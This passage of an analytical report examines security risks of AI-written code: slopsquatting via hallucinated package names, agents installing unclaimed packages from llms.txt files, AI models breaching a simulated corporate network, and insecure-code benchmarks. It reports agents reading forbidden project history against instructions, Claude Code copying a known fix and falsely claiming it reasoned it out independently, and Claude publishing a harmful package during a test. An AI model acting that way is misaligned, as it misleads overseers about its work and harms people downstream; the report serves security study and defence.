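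Willison's argument fails when an attacker has registered the invented name, because running the code to expose the invented reference, as he recommends, triggers the attack. The installation succeeds, and the attacker's code may run before the developer starts the program. The package can also include a working version of the function the model described, so every test passes.

Hamiel rates this attack, slopsquatting, "fairly low risk". An attacker would have to find out which names a model invents, and Hamiel thinks it highly unlikely that different models, or even different versions of one model, would invent the same name. Someone would then have to install the package in a project that matters. Hamiel worries more about models adding several libraries that do the same job.

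These are reasons to think $x$ is small for any particular name, but they are less reassuring about the total across names. An attacker can register hundreds of names for almost nothing and needs only one of them to reach a valuable machine. Hamiel says later in the same conversation that defenders generally have to deal with every weakness, while an attacker needs to find just one. Researchers can also measure whether models repeat invented names, but Hamiel offered no measurements.

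### Cheaper attacks

An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Many weak systems have probably escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. AI lowers the cost, so less valuable targets become worth attacking, and $x$ rises for mistakes that have been in production for years.

The strongest recent evidence comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the best result AISI had reported was one model, Claude Mythos Preview, completing an attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the new network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs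 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The models began on a machine with network access but no login for the company's Windows systems. They had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research division, which would give them control of its machines. Nobody suggested a method. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

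Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. However, AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. The $168 covers only the use of the model, not what an attacker would spend on getting around safeguards, choosing a victim and profiting from the access. AISI did not test AI-written code, but the result still matters for it, because an accidental flaw in a generated program also gives attackers a way in that nobody planted.

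Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency said that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years, though they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The tools are cheap to run and, for now, noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

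Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief had warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at scale. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements may be consistent, since more attacks can involve AI before the total number of successful attacks rises much. The size of the increase in $x$ is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

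The effect on a flaw that stays in production can be large. If an attacker has a chance $q$ of finding and exploiting it in any month, the chance that this happens at least once in $t$ months is

$$x = 1 - (1-q)^t$$

With $q$ at 1%, a flaw that stays in place for two years has about a 21% chance of being exploited. If cheap automated searching raises $q$ to 10%, that chance rises to 92%. (These values of $q$ are also illustrative.) Finding and fixing the flaw within a month would keep the chance at 10% even at the higher rate. AI can help, and the NCSC's chief said it was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. But many people look for flaws in a widely used product, while the team that wrote a company's own password-reset page may be the only people checking it.

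### Where the formula misleads

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated. Attackers prefer valuable targets, so the chance of exploitation tends to rise with the damage. Let $X$ be 1 if someone exploits a flaw and 0 otherwise. The expected damage from that flaw is then

$$E[XD] = E[X]\,E[D] + \text{Cov}(X, D)$$

and the formula leaves out the covariance, the last term. Suppose a company has 100 escaped flaws. Ninety-nine would each cost $1,000 if exploited and one would cost $1 million, for an average of $10,990. If attackers exploit one flaw at random, the expected loss is $10,990. If they look for the best one and find it, the loss is $1 million, about 91 times as much.

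A related problem arises when many users get the same mistake. The worked example assumed that every invented name was equally common, so an attacker who held 1% of the names received 1% of the installations. Suppose instead that one of 100 invented names accounts for 60 of the 300 mentions. An attacker who registers that name still holds 1% of the names but gets 60 hostile installs instead of 3. Within one company, later thefts of the same key might add little to the damage. But if the 60 installs happen at 60 companies that use the same model, each company suffers its own loss, possibly all in the same week.

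Checks can also fail together. Two checks that each miss 10% of mistakes will together miss 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they miss the same mistakes. Such overlap could easily happen when a model writes both a password function and its tests, since a model that leaves out the salt may also leave out the test for it.

Even a single check can have a misleading escape rate if the mistakes it misses are the dangerous ones. If the company replaced its approved-package list with a program that checks whether each package exists in the registry, the program would stop 297 of the 300 invented names, and the company could truthfully report that it catches 99% of them. But the three names it let through would be the three that the attacker had registered. The expected loss on the build machine would still be $1.5 million a month, compared with $15,000 for the approved list, which blocks 99%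 of the hostile packages.

The factors can also offset one another. If a better model cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, but reviewers respond by reading less carefully and miss 30% of mistakes instead of 10%, the same number of mistakes escape review.

Finally, an average can make a rare, ruinous loss look affordable. With the approved list in place, the average loss of $15,000 a month comes from the build machine's roughly 3% monthly chance of a $500,000 loss. Over a year, the chance of at least one such loss is about 30%, assuming that the installs are independent. A small company with $300,000 in reserve would therefore have about a 30% chance of going out of business, even though its reserve exceeds the average yearly loss of $180,000. Halving the model's error rate would lower that chance to about 16%, while moving the installs to a container without credentials would bring it close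 to zero.

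## Invented packages and components that an attacker can register

Measurements from 2024 and 2026 partly support Hamiel's view that slopsquatting is "fairly low risk". Contrary to what Hamiel expected, different models share the most common invented names, but attackers have made little visible use of them so far.

### How the attack works

An attacker asks one or more models ordinary programming questions and collects the package names in the answers. The attacker then looks up each name in the registry and publishes malicious packages under some of the unregistered names. When a model later gives one of those names to a developer or an agent who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the machine where it was installed. The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

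The attack costs very little. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews new packages before publication. The main expense is collecting answers from models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers from five models for about $1,160.

Two older attacks also hide malicious code behind a believable package name. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name to catch people who mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publicly registers the name of a company's internal package, so that a badly configured installer fetches the public version. Security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that this worked against Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. In slopsquatting, the attacker registers a name that a model has invented,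 so the attack needs neither a typing mistake nor a leaked internal name.

The three attacks can overlap, since an invented name may also look like a misspelling. But only 13% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, according to *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). A tool that checks only for names that close to a real one would have missed the rest.

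### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large study of invented packages. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers compared every package name with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

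The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open-source model, a small version of DeepSeek Coder, had 13.63%.

Another figure from this study, 19.7%, is the share of invented names among 2.23 million package references. People often quote it as if it were the share of AI-written programs that contain an invented package. Most of the references did not come from the code itself. Only 7% of the outputs contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model twice per sample to list the required packages, once showing it the code and once showing it the original question. A developer might ask the same thing after a missing-module error, but a model that has to list packages has more chances to invent one.

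Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented package names recur by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by running each prompt a few times.

This repetition also explains why changing the sampling settings did little to reduce the rate of invented names. Lowering the temperature reduced it somewhat, but sampling only from the most probable tokens raised it slightly, because the invented name was often the most probable one. Deleted packages made up only 0.17% of the invented Python names, so old training data was not the main cause. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

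### Models from 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and published corrected results in November. This fourth version of the paper replaces all the figures in the earlier versions, which are still in circulation. It reports the share of package references that are invented, as in the 2024 study, and the share of answers that contain at least one invented reference. An answer that names ten packages, one of them invented, counts as one invented reference out of ten in the first rate and as one affected answer in the second.

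| Model | Invented share of package references | Answers with an invented reference | Prompts with no usable code in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, so its position in the table is weak evidence of how it performs at higher settings.

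All five models invented package names at higher rates in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 pattern. Prompts written by a language model also produced more invented names than real Stack Overflow questions did. A test that uses only popular human questions may therefore underestimate the rate for unusual requests.

Differences in method make it hard to tell whether the best models' apparent lack of progress since 2024, when the commercial average was 5.2%, is real. Churilov took package names from installation commands and import lines in the answers, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking for a list. The method can make a large difference. When Li and Gao put plain programming questions to GPT-4o-mini, 8% of the Python packages in its answers did not exist. The figure rose to 37% when they also asked the model to recommend a package.

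DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the table, has a rate close to those of the commercial models. This doesn't mean that open models in general have caught up, because DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas the open models in the 2024 study were small enough for many people to run on their own hardware.

The new rates have other limits. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data, which would lower the rates. Churilov collected one answer per prompt and did not test agents that can search the web or query a registry. Such an agent could correct many invented names before anyone saw them.

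### How measurement errors inflate the rates

The corrections in Churilov's fourth version lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import lines for real packages whose import name differs from their registry name, as with `import jwt` and PyJWT. Another 51 were for packages that already existed when the model generated the references but were missing from the outdated list used in earlier versions. Another 44 broke the registries' naming rules, so no attacker could have registered them. The remaining 12 were spelling variants or names whose status Churilov could not establish.

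The new version checks each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer, so a name that someone registered after the model invented it still counts as a hallucination.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small coding models that run on a user's own machine, reports that an automatic classifier labelled 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%, as hallucinated. Only half of the 179 were absent from PyPI. The classifier had flagged the other half, which did exist, because their registry entries looked suspicious. The share of names missing from PyPI was therefore about 11%, half the classifier's figure.

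Some of the names that did exist were still poor recommendations. The classifier flagged `pil` 36 times, and the package developers normally want is Pillow. Installing the wrong real package is also a security risk, but a rate that combines such cases with invented names doesn't show how many names an attacker could register. The 21.7% figure happens to match the 2024 average for open-source models, but the two measure different things.

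Even at 11%, the small models invented names at more than twice the rate of any model in Churilov's test. The prompts and methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the 3.6–5.0% range may not apply to companies that run small models locally to keep their code private.

### Which names recur, and who registers them

In the 2024 study, 81% of invented names appeared in only one model's output. In Churilov's data, however, all five models invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all invented references. They are natural targets for an attacker, since a single package could reach users of four AI companies.

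Models from different companies can invent the same package names, likely because they share training text and naming habits. Several companies may train their models on a popular tutorial that refers to a package by an informal name. Models may also apply a real naming pattern to packages that don't exist. Improving one company's model would do little about names that all the others still suggest.

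Outsiders can register only some invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, but the part before the slash is an npm scope where only the scope's existing owner can publish. PyPI also bans some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. In spring 2026, its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names available on the Python part of an earlier list of shared names, which had more than 100 entries. The security firm Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov has not updated these figures for the corrected list.

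Churilov accidentally left the full list of shared names online from April 30 to November 7, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names helps attackers. By the end of that period, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. A more careful comparison of similar names also found no increase, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes a rise of more than 2.5 percentage points. But people had downloaded the archived copy only 20 times, so attackers may not have noticed it.

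Registration alone doesn't show that anyone planned an attack. Of the 25 packages, one carried malware and npm removed it. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The worked example in the previous section assumed that attackers held 1% of invented names, but on this evidence the share could be from 0.04%, if only the known case was malicious, to about 1%.

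Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. npm had put placeholders under 13 of these names to keep others from using them. The data do not show whether attackers chose any of the 23 because a model had invented it. The attackers may have picked believable names for other reasons, and the models may later have produced the same names because they were believable.

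### When the request already contains a false name

The rates so far are for models that invent package names themselves. A developer may also ask for a package that doesn't exist, perhaps after misremembering its name or copying it from another model's answer. Dasu and colleagues put such names in requests for code in several programming languages and recorded how often 17 open-weight models wrote the code anyway.

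| Planted component | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| PyPI package (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Java interface | 33% | 15% |

Each row is based on only 6 to 20 prompts, so small differences between languages mean little. DeepSeek V3.2 invented under 5% of package references in response to ordinary requests in Churilov's test, but it accepted all 22 of the false npm and Rust names here. For one of them, it wrote an installation command, several usage examples and a security tip. A developer who got the name from a colleague would probably take such a detailed answer as confirmation that the package exists.

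The models did much better when the mistake was obvious, fabricating something in only 14% of cases where a request misspelled a real package's name. Wording also mattered across all the impossible requests, with a hallucination rate of 64% when the prompt asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. This comparison is less certain because each prompt appeared with only one wording, but it suggests a risk for systems that automatically turn work tickets into prompts. Tickets usually describe a task as already settled, and there may be no one to question a false name.

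### Domains, accounts and CI plugins

Attackers can also claim names outside package registries. Li and Gao tested four older models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1) on other components as well. The table shows the range of average hallucination rates across the four models.

| Component | Share that did not exist | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Package, in five languages | 33–53% | The free package name |
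| GitHub account | 6–18% | The free account name |
| Web domain | 2–3% | The domain, which may be for sale |
| CI plugin | 70–96% | The GitHub account in the plugin's address, if it is free |
| Version of a real CI plugin | 2–9% | Some way to add that version to the plugin's repository |

The rates of invented packages are high partly because Li and Gao included prompts that required one or five packages. PHP also raised the rates, because its package names need both a vendor and a product name, and the models often gave only one.

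The CI plugin rates are the most worrying because a plugin may have access to the pipeline's credentials. But an outsider cannot create a missing plugin if its GitHub account exists and only the repository is missing. Li and Gao found that between 15% and 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins were available to register. Registering one such account can let an attacker create many recommended plugins. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recommended 26 different plugins under a single account that did not exist.

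An invented version of a real plugin is harder to exploit. GPT-4o-mini recommended version 23 of a plugin whose latest version was 3. Li and Gao suggest that an attacker could add the missing version through a pull request, but the plugin's maintainers would normally have to accept it.

Web addresses carry a different risk because a page may load code from them without any installation. Li and Gao found hundreds of links to invented npm packages on content delivery networks that serve npm files directly to web pages. If an attacker publishes one of these packages, the network will deliver the attacker's file to everyone who visits a page containing the link. Models also recommend expired domains. GPT-4o-mini gave camanjs.com after the domain had expired and gone on sale. The site had belonged to an image-editing library that still had 433 downloads a week.

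Researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, use the term "phantom squatting" for registering domains that AI models invent. They describe a coding assistant that writes a program containing an invented address for a company's benefits portal, and an attacker who then registers the domain. The program would contact the attacker's server each time it ran, so the attacker could collect whatever it sent, perhaps including login details.

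Li and Gao's figures describe older models, since all four date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer errors with plugins and accounts, particularly when they can check GitHub.

### When the documentation is wrong

An agent can also install an unclaimed package that no model invented. Many websites now publish an `llms.txt` file, which gives AI agents a short guide to the site and often includes installation commands. In August 2026, researchers at Pandex searched these files for references to unregistered packages and domains. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found such references on 120.

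Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 faulty references, including mistyped names and packages that had moved, had disappeared, or did not exist yet. The two outlets give different file totals, 8,265 and 8,565, and one of them may be a misprint.

The researchers registered some of the unclaimed names and published packages that only contacted them when installed. The first contact came after four minutes. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of the packages, and a few dozen more companies or systems followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

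Here the agents followed the documentation, and a model that never invented a name would have run the same commands. A language model may have generated some of the faulty files, but TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes and abandoned packages as possible causes. The experiment provides little evidence of how often models hallucinate, but it shows that agents inside large companies will install an unknown package soon after it appears. Laboratory tests of invented names leave out this step of the slopsquatting attack.

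### Has anyone been harmed?

A confirmed case of slopsquatting would need evidence that a model invented a package name, that an attacker then registered it, and that someone installed the package on a model's advice and suffered a loss. None of the incidents described here meets all these conditions.

The Pandex work and an earlier experiment that Spracklen and colleagues describe were both demonstrations by researchers. In the earlier one, a researcher published a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and built it into other software. Both show that the attack can reach real users, but neither caused the damage that malware would have.

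According to Tom's Hardware, Pandex found one case in which someone had already used a faulty reference to spread real malware. A malicious npm package called `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, after the login service Clerk, also has a name that looks like one a model might invent. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, says that it contained no working code. On installation, it sent the user's login name, the machine's name and the current folder to an outside server. An attacker could use this information to find out which companies had installed the package before sending anything more harmful. The entry classes the package as typosquatting or dependency confusion and lists no victims.

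Malware also reached real machines during an Anthropic test, according to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Claude found an unclaimed package name in a document and published a harmful package under that name on the public PyPI, where 15 legitimate systems downloaded it. Unlike a hallucinated package name, this one had not been invented by a model.

The clearest financial danger comes from a related attack, in which attackers publish their own package and make it attractive to coding agents, so they don't need to predict an invented name. The security firm ReversingLabs has tracked one such npm package, `@validate-sdk/v2`, which is presented as a tool for encoding and checking data but steals any secrets it can find. In February, a change to an automated cryptocurrency trading program added the package, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets and funds. ReversingLabs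 attributes the package to Famous Chollima, a hacking group that security firms link to North Korea, and says the group's AI-written packages have fooled coding agents more often than people.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that slopsquatting is rare. A victim who finds a malicious package can see its name and code, but usually not where the name came from. The developer may have closed the chat months earlier. Investigators have good reason to classify such an incident as typosquatting, as the Clerk entry shows. Still, attackers have easier methods that work, such as publishing a package that an agent will find by searching, which doesn't require guessing what name a model will invent.

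### Which defences work

The simplest defence is to look up each name before installing it, but, as in the worked example, this lets through names that an attacker has registered. In November, a lookup would have rejected about 99% of Churilov's 2,282 invented names but accepted the 25 that someone had registered.

A registry lookup can still improve a model's answers. *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tests Rubino's registry-lookup tool on 30 names that models were known to invent. Without the tool, the ten models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names, and a small coding model did worst. With it, none accepted more than 3%. Rubino ran the test as the tool's vendor. The test used names already known to be false, so it doesn't show how the tool would handle a name that an attacker had registered the day before.

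Developers can also ask the model whether a package exists. Li and Gao had GPT-4o-mini list the packages in its own answer, confirm each one separately and rewrite the code with only the confirmed packages. The share of invented packages fell from about 7.5% to 3.6%. An attacker can make an invented name pass a registry lookup by registering it, but this doesn't change what an already trained model has learned. However, the model may reject a legitimate package that is newer than its training data. Results vary widely between models. In a similar test by Spracklen and colleagues, self-checking reduced DeepSeek Coder's rate from 16.1% to 13.0% but barely changed CodeLlama's.

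An approved list works better than a simple lookup because someone must approve each package before developers or agents can install it. The company enforces the list through its own registry or a filter in front of the public one. Registering an invented name then gains an attacker nothing unless a reviewer lets the package in. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and reactive, since someone has to keep them up to date. A team under pressure may approve requests after checking only that the package exists and has a convincing description, which would bring back the weakness of the simple lookup. A package list also doesn't cover CI plugins or web addresses, which need rules of their own.

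Lockfiles give limited protection against slopsquatting. A lockfile is stored in the repository and records the exact version of each package, usually with a hash of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same code. This helps if an attacker takes over a package that the team already uses. But when a developer first installs an invented package, the tool records the malicious version in the lockfile, and every colleague then gets an exact copy. Lockfiles are more useful when the build machine refuses to install anything they don't list, because a new package can then enter the pipeline only through a visible change to the file, which a reviewer may question. The developer's own machine remains exposed because the first installation happens there.

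Some package managers can also refuse versions newer than a set age, such as seven days. This gives security firms time to find malware, and it would have blocked the package that Claude published, which was online for only about an hour. It works less well against a patient attacker. When Churilov checked the registries, all 25 names had been registered for at least 38 days, so a seven-day wait would have blocked only versions released in the past week. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of `@validate-sdk/v2` since October 2025, about four months before the trading program added it. A waiting period helps only if someone detects the malware in that time and the registry or the user's scanner acts on the warning.

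Registries can protect all developers by banning invented names so that attackers can't register them. This requires no action from developers. Invented references are so concentrated that banning the 104 names all five models share would remove much of the risk, and some of those names already can't be registered. The remaining names are much harder to cover because there are thousands of them and each new model may add more. Registries also need researchers to report the names. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site directed people to a bug-bounty programme poorly suited to them.

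Model developers can try to reduce invented package names through training. Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek Coder on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51% to 25%, a loss few developers would accept. Such training often uses the package registry to decide which names are real. Churilov notes that if an attacker registers an invented name beforehand, the name passes this check and the training teaches the model to recommend the malicious package.

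Retrieval avoids retraining by giving the model relevant information with the request. Spracklen and colleagues built a database from the 20,000 most popular Python packages and added the five closest matches to each prompt. CodeLlama's hallucination rate fell from 26.3% to 13.4%, and DeepSeek Coder's from 16.1% to 12.2%. These were small models from 2023, and current ones may make better use of the information. The choice of source matters at least as much as the model. It is hard for an attacker to get a package into a database of established ones, but an agent that searches the open web may find an outdated `llms.txt` file and install whatever an attacker has since published under a package name listed there.

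## How often models write working code that is insecure

Checking package names does not catch security flaws in code that uses only real packages, such as unsalted password hashes. Published rates of insecure code range from 6% to almost 90% of working programs. Most of this variation comes from the choice of tasks, and differences in the denominator cause some of the confusion about it.

### What a rate is a share of

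Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked coding agents to add 186 features to real open-source projects. They call this benchmark SusVibes. The agent that did best on function, SWE-Agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8%. The insecure share of its working code is therefore

$$1 - \frac{11.8}{57} \approx 79.3\%$$

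A team that tests its code and discards whatever fails doesn't ship the 43% of solutions that don't work, so the relevant figure for that team is 79.3%, the share of working solutions that are insecure. The joint rate, the 11.8% of all solutions that are both working and secure, is better for comparing agents. A program that does nothing passes every security test, but an agent can't raise its joint rate by writing such programs because they don't work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, recommends the joint rate for this reason.

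Even publicity for a single study can confuse the share of working code that is secure with the share of all answers that are both working and secure. In a study reported in July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested two Google models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The 200 tasks came from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. The security vendor Checkmarx paid for the work. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, and 24% to 36% of that code was secure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the same 24% to 36% as a share of all answers. The two readings differ by about six points at most, because nearly all the code worked. Much less of the code worked in the SusVibes result, so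 the same confusion there would turn 11.8% of all answers into 20.7%, the share of working code.

### How a flaw passes its tests

A function that hashes a password with `sha256(pw)` and no salt is insecure but can pass ordinary unit tests. One test might compare the hash of a sample password with a known digest, and another might check that the right password logs a user in and a wrong one doesn't. The first test would reject the secure version, because a salted function returns a different value on every call. Rahman and colleagues wrote a security test that hashes the same password twice and requires the two results to differ. The test is only a few lines long, but a developer has to know about salts to think of writing it.

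Code can pass ordinary tests and still be insecure, so running more of them doesn't solve the problem. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, even though the model's instructions included the rule about overlaps. The public tests checked that the programs reassembled messages correctly but never required them to refuse a message.

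Test feedback may even make a program less secure. When another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote web-server code without tests to run, 25% of attacks succeeded. When it repaired its code until every functional test passed, 42% succeeded. Chance may account for part of the rise, since the rate was 25% again in a third setting. But the effect is plausible, because a repair that makes a failing test pass can also make the code accept input it should reject.

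### Benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities

SusVibes builds its tasks from changes that fixed a known vulnerability in a Python project. In the first version of the paper, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained that they go back to the code just before the fix and have an AI agent delete the whole feature around the flaw. Another agent writes a request for the missing feature, without security advice. The project's existing tests check whether a solution works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. A task qualifies only if the old, vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the fixed code passes both. One task is to write a method that clones a repository, and a solution fails unless it checks for unsafe options.

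These tasks require editing an average of 175 lines in a project of about 236,000 lines. The joint rate averaged below 10% across the 12 combinations of agent and model that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and Endor Labs, a vendor of security tools for coding agents, has since run newer models on the original 200-task version. The table shows part of the June 2026 leaderboard from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

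| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

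Claude Code produced working code far more often with Opus 4.6 than with Sonnet 4, but the insecure share of that code hardly changed. The software around the model also affects the results. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks securely in Cursor than in Codex, but a larger share of its working code in Cursor was insecure. Each combination of model and software tried each task once, so the 1.6-point gap between the top two rates of code that was both working and secure is only about three tasks. Endor Labs ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in a later round.

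*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs open-source programs on many unusual inputs to find crashes. Each task gives the agent the project as it stood when a developer first introduced a flaw. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best one produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

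*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), the newest benchmark of this type, turns each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size. The agent fills in the function that contained the flaw, writes the whole file, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. In one scenario, a service mounts storage by running a system command. The specification describes what the command must do but not how to start it, so an agent can start it in a way that lets a user's input run as a separate command.

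Six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%, so at least 66% and at most 82% of each model's working code was insecure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working, secure code. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, reports rates of 59.8% working and 19.0% secure for the same model on the Endor Labs leaderboard, so about 68% of its working code was insecure there too. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were released in November, too late for the 450-task test.

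Agents wrote working code less often on larger tasks, but their code was no less secure. Agents that took more turns did not write safer code. The best model wrote secure code at all three task sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so an agent that avoids a flaw when writing one function may well introduce it when writing the whole file.

### Models that have already seen the fix

Benchmarks made from public vulnerabilities are prone to what researchers call contamination, because the fixes are public too. A model may have seen the fix in its training data, or an agent may find it in the test environment.

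*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit of the Endor Labs leaderboard that found 182 confirmed cases in which an agent had recovered a known fix, contrary to its instructions. After the audit, Endor Labs lowered the joint rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor from 24.7%, a record at the time, to 20.7%. It lowered the same model's score in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%.

In 137 of the 182 cases, the model had apparently remembered the fix. For a task from the Plone web system, it reproduced the original developers' comments and lists of permitted file types, none of which appeared in the request. Other solutions included the official identifier of a vulnerability that nobody had mentioned to the agent. Most of the remaining cases involved the web or the project's change history. Endor Labs explains that each SusVibes task includes that full history, and that agents often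 read it despite instructions not to.

Six cases involved a fixed copy of the code elsewhere on the machine. While working on the template library Mako, Claude Code found an installed copy of the repaired version, printed its source and copied the function character for character. It also falsely reported that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", though its log contained no earlier draft or idea for the fix.

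Contamination tends to make agents look safer than they would be on new code, which has no published fix for the model to have memorized. Using a memorized fix is fine in everyday work, where developers want an agent to use all the information it has. Endor Labs' count is probably incomplete, since the clearest evidence was long copied comments, and a model can reproduce a memorized fix without copying its comments.

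The audit also corrected scoring errors. The old method compared the number of failed tests with an allowance, and it marked one task in the image library Pillow as secure even though the only security test had failed. The re-evaluation raised some scores. For example, GPT-5.4's score in Codex rose by 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues took more precautions. They removed the change history, compiled files and stored packages, blocked the agents' network access, and checked that pasting the fix into the vulnerable code as comments would not pass the tests. They added this last check because many of the inherited tests only searched the source text. These precautions cannot remove anything a model memorized in training, and 115 of the 150 vulnerabilities are public. Security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' code.

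Models can reproduce vulnerabilities even when these were publicly documented before the models were trained. Lagonsin reports that this happened in Kabanov's study.

### Benchmarks written for the purpose

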